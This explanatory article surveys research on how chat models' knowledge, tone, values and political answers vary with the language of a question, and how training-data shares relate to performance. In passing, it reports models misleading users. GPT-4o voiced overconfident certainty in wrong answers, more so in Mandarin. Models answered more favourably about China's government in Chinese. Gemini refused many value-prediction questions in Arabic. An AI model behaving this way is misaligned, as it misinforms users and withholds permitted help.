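Using Greek doesn't help the model recall facts for the culture-neutral questions, so the 10-point drop estimates how much worse the model is at Greek than at English. Weaker Greek should also lower the score on the questions about Greece, but that score drops only two points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to better access to local knowledge through Greek, which would offset most of the effect of weaker Greek. They call this advantage "masked" because someone who saw only the second row would miss it and conclude that English was the better choice.

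This subtraction works poorly in percentage points, because a 10-point drop means something different on easy questions than on hard ones. Odds are more comparable. In the example, switching to Greek lowers the odds of a right answer on neutral questions from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The same proportional fall in odds would take the score on questions about Greece from 60 to 47 percent. The model scores 58 percent on them in Greek, 11 points higher than we would expect from its command of the language.

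Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model, common in educational testing, that gives each question a difficulty and each AI model a separate ability for each language and kind of question. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which makes ability a logarithm of odds. They then calculate three gaps:

- **Global gap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on culture-neutral questions.
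- **Local gap:** the same difference on culture-specific questions.
- **Knowledge gap:** the local gap minus the global gap.

In the example, these are −0.54, −0.08 and +0.46 if all questions in a set are treated as equally hard. A positive knowledge gap means that the local language helps with local questions more than the model's proficiency would suggest.

The experiment covered 79 models and 13 languages. The neutral questions came from Global-MMLU. The culture-specific ones came from collections of local exam questions, so they include history and law as well as daily life. Native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge and checked Claude Sonnet 4's English translations.

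| Languages, from least to most digital text | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

On neutral questions, every model did better in English than in each local language, with an average global gap of −0.79. At that gap, a model with a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 51 percent chance in the local language. Results on local questions were mixed, with models doing better in the local language mainly when it was Chinese or French. But the knowledge gap was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language. The four leading models tested, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6,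 had the smallest language penalties, and in most languages they did better on local questions in the local language than in English. Similarly, translating questions about local facts into English lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude in INCLUDE-2.0.

However, the method may exaggerate the knowledge gap. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on neutral questions and the English score on local ones. Both effects widen the knowledge gap, even if the local language gives no better access to knowledge. Memorised exam questions would also widen it, since a model is more likely to have seen a question in its original language. A fairer test would include neutral questions written in Greek or Telugu and translated into English.

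Zhang and colleagues also conclude that weak results in a local language come largely from poor proficiency rather than missing knowledge. Their data support only part of this, because the knowledge gap compares two languages and can be positive even for a model that knows very little about Nepal in either.

Training a model further on one language can improve its proficiency without adding much local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, and all five answered local questions better in their own language than in English. The Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap than general models, while the Persian and Arabic ones had a slightly smaller gap.

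The language of the test may also explain why studies disagree about whether models outperform foreign ones on questions about their home country. On CulturalBench, which is in English, GPT-4o scored 64.6 percent on questions about East Asia, higher than the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen. On BLEnD's questions about China, the Chinese model Qwen1.5-32B beat GPT-4 by 1.8 points in Chinese but lost by 1.6 points in English. The BLEnD differences are small, but Zhang and colleagues also found that Chinese models benefited more than others from answering local questions in Chinese.

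### The setting a model assumes

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) examines what setting a model assumes when a question asking for advice names no country or culture. Jain and Chopra studied a large collection of real conversations, then wrote 20 such questions on subjects including health, business and education. They put the questions to five small and medium-sized open models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and collected ten answers to each question in each language. Another AI model, Cohere's Command A, rated the quality of the answers out of five.

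All five models did best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Jain and Chopra translated some answers between English and Hindi to check whether the grader was harsher on some languages than others. Answers first written in English still scored higher, even when the grader read them in Hindi. Grader bias therefore probably does not explain the lower Hindi scores, but Jain and Chopra did not run this check for Swahili or Hebrew.

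Jain and Chopra then translated every answer into English and had an AI model label its cultural setting as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. Most labels matched the language of the question, so a request in Hindi for advice tended to get an answer set in India. The list had no label for an answer that could apply anywhere, which probably exaggerated the link. Still, in a study of legal and official rules, Wang and Suresh found the same tendency in stronger models, including GPT-5.4.

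Language also affected factual answers. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 CulturalBench questions and gave them to one model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about the same country changed significantly with the language. Adding random text to the questions also lowered its scores, but by about the same amount whichever text they added, so the effect of language was more than ordinary sensitivity to wording.

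They argue that some answers are worse because the model assumes a different setting. But their experiments show only that setting and quality both change with the language, and a model with poor Swahili would give worse advice whatever setting it assumed. Researchers could separate the effects of setting and language by asking for advice set in Kenya and in the United States, each in both English and Swahili.

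### Many customs in one country

A question about what "people in Ethiopia" eat at a wedding assumes that they all eat much the same thing. BLEnD's data cast doubt on such assumptions, because on average only 3.2 of the five people from a place gave the most common answer to a question. The five who answered for Ethiopia were all men under 40, and four had a master's degree. All five for Assam were women, and three of the five for North Korea had spent less than half their lives there.

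Myung and colleagues acknowledge that so few people cannot represent a country. They partly allow for variety by accepting every answer that a resident gave and by treating West Java separately from the rest of Indonesia. However, an uncommon custom still counts as correct only if one of the five residents mentioned it.

Chiu and colleagues also allow several correct answers, but at least four of five people from the place must agree on each one, so models aren't judged by one person's odd opinion. This rule helped cut the test from over 3,000 questions to 1,696, and the discarded questions probably included many about customs that really do vary. For Britain and the United States, the team kept some questions by asking a narrower group. For instance, people in England often couldn't answer questions about Welsh customs, so the team asked people in Wales instead. The recruitment service couldn't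 select such groups in most other countries.

Results from the harder version of CulturalBench suggest that models treat cultures as too uniform. Models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one right answer but only 20.9 percent on questions with several, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, where both chopsticks and spoons may be correct. People's scores fell by just 6.1 points. Only 142 questions had several right answers, but the difference is too large to be chance. Models can recognize variety within a culture. When Myung and colleagues asked GPT-4 what people in China eat during Ramadan, it described the meals of Chinese Muslims and added that other Chinese people eat as usual.

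*Global PIQA* organises its tests by language and dialect rather than by country. Its contributors chose their own topics, and one group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. *Global PIQA* describes its results as snapshots from the people who took part, who may not represent a whole culture. This is a reasonable way to address concerns about representation, but letting groups choose their own topics makes scores harder to compare, because the topics may differ greatly in difficulty.

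None of these tests draws on a representative sample of a country's people. The contributors are mostly researchers, people the researchers know, or workers on online platforms. Their customs are probably better documented online than those of farmers, older people or small minorities, so the scores likely overstate what models know about the rest of the population.

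## How do a model's tone, values and political answers change with the language?

The language of a question can change how warmly a chat model answers, how readily it challenges the user and how favourably it describes a government. Its answers to survey questions about values also change, but they seldom move closer to the views of people who speak that language. In most comparisons, models' answers resemble those of people in a few rich countries, such as Germany and the Netherlands, whatever the language. Some of the variation may be appropriate politeness, but some leaves users worse informed.

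### Claude's manner in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares Claude's answers in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. It draws on 309,815 conversations from May 2026 in which users asked for something with no single right answer, such as advice or feedback. The conversations are split evenly among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7), with about 5,000 for each model in each language.

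An earlier Anthropic study had listed 3,307 values that Claude's answers expressed. The researchers grouped them by hand into 339, and an AI model marked each as present or absent in every conversation. Some values tend to appear together. For example, an encouraging answer is often also positive, and less often rigorous. The researchers applied a statistical technique to these patterns to place every conversation on four scales, which Anthropic calls axes. They also adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Otherwise Claude might look warmer in Hindi just because more Hindi speakers had asked for comfort.

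| Axis | Languages furthest towards the first value | Languages furthest towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

"Execution" here means giving a polished, confident result instead of dwelling on doubts. Claude's responses varied most between languages in warmth and candour, and less on the other two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrases and jokes, and praised users' ideas more. In English and Russian, it more often challenged an assumption, corrected a detail or asked for evidence. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different opinions of its quality.

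Anthropic describes the differences between its models as small compared with the differences between conversations. Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three, was 0.17 standard deviations warmer than average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of its conversations were warmer than the overall average. Few users would notice a difference that small from one answer.

The four axes capture about 15 percent of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and language accounts for only part of that. The labels are another weakness. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so it was judging its own answers and those of closely related models. It may also have labeled ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth. Anthropic checked labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages,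 but could not rule out remaining bias.

The users may also differ in ways the adjustments missed. If Hindi speakers on Claude.ai are younger than Russian speakers, for example, Claude may be responding to signs of their age. Sending Claude the same business plan in all 20 languages would show whether the language itself makes a difference, but that would no longer be a study of real conversations.

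### More favourable answers about China in Chinese

Political answers can change in substance as well as tone. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments that control their media already influence chat models through the training text. They asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users, and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

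To find out why, the team searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, for passages that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. The share was as high as 24 percent among Chinese documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. AI companies might have removed such text before training, so the team gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages.

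The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on state-scripted news. After training on only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* reports that the original model, asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, said that it was. After training on 64,000 documents, the model called China democratic and cited the term "people's democracy". The training also made answers in other languages more favourable, especially in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, which share some tokens with it.

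The experiment shows that state media can cause such a shift, at least in a fairly small model from 2023. It doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media and how much from other Chinese text, whose authors may support the government or avoid criticising it. It also didn't imitate the way censorship removes critical text from the web.

Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to most of one language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the country's language favoured the government more than their answers in English did, but there was little difference where the press was free. This is only a correlation. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers suspect a side effect of training rather than deliberate manipulation, but worry that governments could exploit it.

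The team audited the commercial models in 2023 and 2024 and has since repeated the tests on current models. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

### Whose survey answers do models resemble?

Another way to study a model's values is to give it questions from an opinion survey and see which country's answers are closest to its own. Most researchers use the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, work, sexuality and trust in government. Its latest wave includes over 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

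Suppose that 60 percent of people in a country call religion very important, 30 percent fairly important and 10 percent not very important, and nobody chooses the fourth option, "not at all important". If a model answers "not very important", it is two steps from the largest group, one step from the next and none from the last, which averages 1.5 steps across all respondents. Dividing by three, the largest possible distance, gives 0.5. If the model answers "fairly important" when asked in the local language, the distance falls by 0.27 to 0.23. Even the best answer, "very important", leaves a distance of 0.17, because no single answer can match everyone when respondents disagree.

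*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of measure with 101 questions in seven languages. In one condition, the researchers changed only the language. In another, they named a country and asked the model to predict how someone from there would answer. They compared both results with the model's default English answers.

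| Model | Size of change, language only | Movement towards speakers' views, language only | Movement towards the country's views, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved answers by more than a tenth of the scale, but about as often away from speakers' views as towards them. Asking the models to predict those views gave closer matches, so the models contain more information about opinion in countries such as Jordan and India than their ordinary answers show. They predicted views on religion best and did poorly on trust in institutions. Gemini's results are less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction questions and refused many in Arabic.

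A model built for a region does not necessarily predict the views of people there better than a general model does. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini. When the Arabic model, Jais, was prompted to predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, its answers moved slightly further from theirs on average.

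*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages, also found that naming a culture in the prompt helps more than changing the language. Naming the culture in English worked as well as naming it in the culture's own language. But neither naming a culture nor changing the language overcame the models' tendency to reflect the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models' answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.

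*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly. Claude's answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th at 0.77, and Libya was last at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a national average can reach 10 only if everyone chooses 10, so any person who gives that answer is also outside the range.

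Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Adding a sentence that named the user's country, such as Egypt or Sweden, sometimes changed the tone, but three times out of four it left the position behind the advice unchanged. Claude itself rated these positions, though a human rater closely agreed on a sample of 40. The experiment varied the country, not the language, so it doesn't show whether the same father would get different advice in Arabic.

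### How stable are the answers?

Survey questions force a model to choose an option, and small changes in the question can change its choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also re-examined an earlier study of models' preferences and found that its main results did not hold when a model could say it had no preference.

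Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated a well-known study from 2024, in which Tao and colleagues had placed five GPT models on a map of world values near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The new study used 12 models, most of them small. It divided the variation in a model's answers to a question by the variation between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

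The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent). In these cases, rewording a question or asking it again could matter more than the choice of model. Telling one model to answer in a friendly or combative tone moved it 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about homosexuality also varied with the wording. In Pourdavood's study, the older Claude Sonnet 4 answered 10 all five times, but the wording was the same each time, which is a much easier test of consistency.

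However, the ratio is little help in judging whether models lean towards Western values, because it compares models with one another and will be high whenever they agree. If all 12 gave nearly the same answers, close to those of Dutch people, a little noise would push the ratio above 1 even though the lean was obvious. All ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map were in the half that favours self-expression over economic and physical security. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the general lean is real but a model's exact position is unreliable. Claims that Claude is closer to Germany than to New Zealand therefore deserve little weight.

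### Raters, reward models and example answers

Post-training could produce these defaults in several ways. In a common method, a second AI model, called a reward model, learns to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B: 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly.

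The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, including answers in languages that none of the raters know. If it was trained mainly on judgments of English answers, it may rightly favor accuracy in Hindi too. But it may also apply English speakers' ideas of how blunt advice should be, or misjudge Hindi answers because it processes Hindi poorly.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study from Meta, reports that existing datasets of people's choices between model answers are almost entirely in English. Its evidence suggests that hiring raters in more countries would not be enough. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests in their own languages. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models nearly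 all favoured secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

Raters can only choose from the answers they see. A religious person who is grieving may want an answer that mentions faith, but can't show that by choosing among four secular answers. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, 60 percent did.

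The example answers that a model imitates in post-training may shape its opinions more than the raters do. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that small Llama and Qwen models expressed during post-training. Models that imitated conversations with GPT-3.5 quickly became more neutral about immigration, while those that imitated another set of AI-written examples became more supportive. Later training on people's preferences changed the models' opinions little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side. When the researchers built pairs that took different sides, the training did change them.

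A model's values may therefore come largely from another AI model's answers, with raters mostly choosing between versions of the same view. But Bhatia and colleagues used public English data and models with at most 8 billion weights, and companies' methods may differ.

It is hard to say how well reward models work outside English. *CroCo* (2026) describes a common benchmark that translates pairs of answers into 23 languages and counts how often a reward model picks the better one. This tests whether the model still picks that answer after translation, but not whether Hindi speakers would have judged it better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found large differences between languages, and every reward model it tested did worst on questions about cultural values.

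Training in a model's intended character may also carry over poorly to some languages. Anthropic suggests this as one possible reason for Claude's differences across languages, since some languages have much less training data. For reasoning, *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that most of the gains from training in one language carried over to others, but less so to Swahili and Telugu. No one has tested whether warmth and candour carry over in the same way.

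Training can fix part of the problem. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) balanced the preferences of different communities when training a reward model, and the model's accuracy for minority groups rose by up to 7 points.

### Good manners or worse service?

A Hindi answer that criticises a business plan gently can be as useful as a blunt Russian one if it names the same weaknesses, but the Hindi speaker gets worse advice if it leaves one out to be kind. Anthropic's study doesn't show which of these happens, because it recorded the values each answer expressed but not the information it contained. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable.

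Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, show how a style that suits a language can still mislead. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, exam questions in five languages and told it to say how sure it was. It expressed strong certainty in 42 percent of its English answers and 80 percent of its Mandarin ones. Of these confident answers, 11 percent of the English ones and 18 percent of the Mandarin ones were wrong. That works out to about five confident mistakes per hundred answers in English and 14 in Mandarin.

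Mandarin speakers tend to use more emphatic phrases than English speakers, so GPT-4o's emphatic style in Mandarin was not unusual. GPT-4o was also somewhat less accurate in Mandarin, which explains part of the difference. But Mandarin speakers still had less help deciding which answers to check.

In Japanese, where speakers often hedge, 59 percent of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak, such as "I think". But when Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up, participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than the same hedge in English. A model may therefore need to express doubt more strongly in Japanese to warn readers equally well in both languages.

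More favourable answers about the Chinese government are harder to defend as good manners, since politeness doesn't require them. The English answers aren't a neutral standard either, because English text has its own biases. But a model that can describe a serious criticism should mention it in both languages.

### Should a model have the same values in every language?

One view is that everyone should get advice based on the same principles, such as equality and personal freedom. A gay teenager who writes in Arabic would then get as much support as one who writes in Dutch. The opposing view, which Pourdavood calls pluralist, is that advice should take account of the society a person lives in. A woman in Bangladesh who defies her family may face very different consequences from a woman in Sweden, so identical advice could be useless or even dangerous to her.

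These views are partly compatible. A model can treat both women as entitled to choose and still warn one of them about risks the other doesn't face. The views conflict over whether the model should also give more weight to family duty when it answers the Bangladeshi woman.

Even if a model should adapt to its users' values, language is a poor guide to those values, just as it is to the country a person lives in. The Meta survey by Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country it covered, so a model that gave every Hindi speaker the average Indian view would misjudge many of them. The results on China suggest another danger: a model that takes its values from text in a language may pick up the government's views instead of the speakers' own.

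The evidence therefore favours keeping facts, risks and the degree of certainty the same in every language, while adapting the model's manner. If a user's values matter to the answer, the model can ask about them or rely on what the user has already said. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values Claude should have, does not specify how those values should vary between languages. Anthropic says that deciding this would mean understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak those languages.

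## How much of the gap comes from the training data?

Chat models do worse in languages with little text on the web, and the amount of text predicts many of their scores fairly well. But newer models do far better than older ones in these languages, even though the mix of languages on the web seems to have changed little. The content of the text also matters, because a page machine-translated from English can help a model learn Hausa without giving it any information about northern Nigeria.

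### Web pages per speaker

Companies rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, note that only 8 percent of Llama 3's training tokens were in languages other than English, but few developers give even that much detail. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having each model generate 100,000 pieces of text and identifying the language of each. Other researchers use Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers train on, as a stand-in for the training data.

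*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a language test from the translation company RWS, lists the share of Common Crawl pages in each of 30 languages as of March 2026. The table compares some of these shares with the share of the world's 8.2 billion people who speak each language, including as a second language.

| Language | Share of pages (percent) | Share of people (percent) | Pages per speaker (German = 100) |
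|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 18 | 62 |
| German | 5.98 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 1.5 | 103 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 4.99 | 13 | 10 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 6.8 | 19 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.005 | 232 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

German has 135 million speakers and 5.98 percent of the pages in the archive. Tamil has 85 million speakers and 0.049 percent of the pages, so there are about 77 times as many pages per German speaker as per Tamil speaker. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has almost as many pages as Tamil.

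Poverty explains part of this, because people who can't afford internet access don't write online. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in poorer countries a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 percent of an average person's budget. Habit also matters. Tagalog has few web pages for its 80 million speakers because the Philippine web is mostly in English.

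These shares depend heavily on who counts and how. Common Crawl (2024) assigns each page to the first language returned by an automatic detector that knows only 160 languages. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. W3Techs (2026) counts whole websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.7 percent. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at only 20 percent of pages.

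OBDILCI and Common Crawl differ widely on some languages. OBDILCI estimates that German has about four times as many pages as Telugu, a language of southern India with 96 million speakers. In Common Crawl the ratio is roughly 300 to one. If OBDILCI is even partly right, Common Crawl has missed a lot of Telugu text. But a model learns only from the text that developers collect, so Telugu's share of Common Crawl may be a better guide to a model's skill in Telugu than a fairer count of the web would be.

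### How well the share predicts a score

In August 2026, the World Bank plotted each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses and concluded, without measuring the models' accuracy, that they lack accuracy in languages with few web addresses. M-GATE tested 53 models by having them translate English sentences into each of 29 languages and then back into English. Three AI judges compared the result with the original and scored how much of the meaning remained, from 0 to 1.

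This design avoids two common problems, because every language gets the same sentences and the judges read only English, so their grasp of Khmer or Fijian doesn't matter. The judges' average scores correlated with those of three professional linguists at 0.78, and agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. But the method doesn't show whether meaning was lost in translating out of English or back into it.

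On the harder half of the sentences, the models averaged 0.88 in German and 0.29 in Fijian. Across all 29 languages, scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, which therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages (r² = 0.74). The pattern also holds separately among Indo-European languages and among the rest.

Because the scale is logarithmic, shares should be compared by their ratio. German has about 60,000 times as many pages as Fijian. Based on those two languages alone, each tenfold increase in share adds about 0.12 points, so an extra thousand pages would help Fijian far more than German.

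Maltese is the clearest exception. It scores about 0.74 with only 0.003 percent of the pages, while Guarani and Quechua, with 0.001 percent, score about 0.3. Burkert and colleagues point to the language's status as an official language of the European Union, which brings professional translations and steady investment. Maltese also uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed many words from Italian, which may help. The test measures only translation, so it doesn't show how well models answer questions about Malta.

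Data share is a weaker guide in Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*. They tested six models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in English and six other languages. The models had to identify a student's misconception in mathematics, choose feedback on a wrong answer and tutor a simulated student. (A fourth task, grading translations, isn't part of the averages below.)

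| Language | Share of Common Crawl, 2025 (percent) | Speakers (millions) | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8 | 1,500 | 70.9 |
| Ukrainian | 0.62 | 39 | 67.8 |
| Arabic | 0.68 | 411 | 67.4 |
| Persian | 0.74 | 127 | 66.2 |
| Hindi | 0.20 | 609 | 63.1 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 12 | 55.3 |
| Telugu | 0.02 | 96 | 49.7 |

The amount of web text in a language predicts these scores much better than the number of speakers does. Hindi has about 15 times as many speakers as Ukrainian but scores almost five points lower. The fit looks nearly perfect, but only with a figure for Czech that is probably a mistake. Burkert and colleagues put Czech at 1.15 percent a year later, and a tenfold rise in one year is hard to believe. If 1.15 percent is right, Czech should rank just behind English, but it ranks second to last.

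Nearly all of the Czech shortfall comes from tutoring. GPT-4o scored 96.9 percent in Czech on misconceptions, almost the same as in English, but as a tutor it scored 43.8 percent in Czech and 94.7 percent in English. Gupta and colleagues found that the conversations kept switching between formal and informal Czech, and they suggest that the language of Czech classrooms barely appears online. A language can have plenty of text but little of the kind a task needs. However, the simulated student was also an AI model, and its poor Czech may have lowered the scores.

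Two of the six models, Mistral Large and Command A, did not officially support Telugu and pulled its average down. GPT-4o scored 95.2 percent in Telugu on misconceptions, only 2.4 points below its English score. The tests were also machine-translated, so bad translations may account for part of every gap.

Neither study shows that more text alone would raise a language's score, because the languages with the most pages also get the most attention in post-training, the best-designed tokenisers and the most tests. Burkert and colleagues' results over time suggest that the amount of text isn't decisive. The average score for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 for models released in 2024 to 0.51 for those of mid-2026, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Over the last year of that period, the shares of Common Crawl in Arabic and English changed little, from 0.68 to 0.65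 percent and from 42.8 to 41.1 percent. If the shares of smaller languages were equally steady, newer models must be learning more from a similar mix of languages, though the total amount of text may have grown.

### Mislabelled text and text written by machines

A few labelling errors can badly distort the data for a language with a small share of the web. Suppose a detector mistakes one English page in 20,000 for Kinyarwanda. English makes up 41 percent of Common Crawl, so these mistakes would amount to 0.002 percent of the archive, which is two thirds of all the pages labelled as Kinyarwanda. A model trained on the pages with that label would be learning mostly from English. The same error rate would hardly affect German. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), built with language community groups, now tests how well detectors identify 109 languages in web text.

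Correctly labelled pages may still be machine translations. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The translations were often poor enough that a program had probably produced them, and such text made up a large part of all online text in lower-resource languages. Much of it seemed to come from low-quality English pages translated in bulk, perhaps to sell advertising.

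Machine translation also tends to be worst for languages with the least native text. When Gupta and colleagues translated short English sentences for their tests, the translations scored 0.64 in Telugu and between 0.79 and 0.84 in the five other languages on an automatic measure of quality. A model trained on such Telugu translations also learns their mistakes.

Small Wikipedias can create a feedback loop of translation errors. Developers value Wikipedia because its text is usually clean, and in a language with few other websites it may supply much of a model's training data. If an enthusiast who doesn't speak the language uses a translation program to add hundreds of articles, the next model trained on them can repeat their errors, and people can then use that model to write more articles. Editors of a large Wikipedia would notice, but a small one may have no active editor who speaks the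 language well.

This has already happened in Greenlandic. In 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles in its Wikipedia, often with machine translators. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the site, deleted most of them and later asked for it to be closed. The case shows how faulty text gets into training data, but not how much it has harmed any model's Greenlandic.

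One remedy is to find better pages. Common Crawl reports in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) that 67 volunteers had helped add the addresses of more than 4,700 pages in languages other than English to the list from which its crawler starts. It then had to look for native speakers to check the quality of the pages.

Native text contains mistakes too, and Burkert and colleagues argue that models come to accept the ones that are common in their training text. M-GATE also tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical. In one Finnish example, three of five models accepted *Thaimaaseen* ("to Thailand"), where standard Finnish requires *Thaimaahan*. The best models judged only about 68 percent of the sentences correctly, when guessing would get 50 percent. Linguists had chosen these sentences to fool AI models, and models did much better on ordinary ones. Still,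 nearly all the models did no better than chance on the Japanese and Polish sets, so a great deal of training text does not prevent this kind of error.

### Learning a language without its society

If a developer translates a million English web pages into Hausa to train a model, the text will contain plenty of Hausa grammar, but the weddings it describes will have bridesmaids and a best man, and its advice on renting a home will assume that renters have a credit score. Even a perfect translation would have this problem, because the facts come from the society that produced the original.

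Translated text should help with most science exams, including the translated ones that companies use to compare languages, because algebra and anatomy are the same in Kano and Chicago. But it can't supply what people in Kano wrote about Kano. A developer who relied on translation could therefore narrow the gap on Global-MMLU while leaving the gap in local knowledge almost unchanged.

Developers also increasingly train models on text written by other AI models. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, give the example of Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on some 10 trillion tokens, about 40 percent of them AI-written. Text generated directly in Hausa would avoid some of the awkwardness of translation, but it could contain only what the model that wrote it had already learned about Hausa life.

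### What it costs to add a language

Researchers can test the data explanation more directly by training many models and varying the text. Longpre and colleagues did this 774 times, with models of up to 8 billion weights, and fitted formulas known as scaling laws to the results. A scaling law predicts how a model's error in guessing the next token falls as the model and its training text grow:

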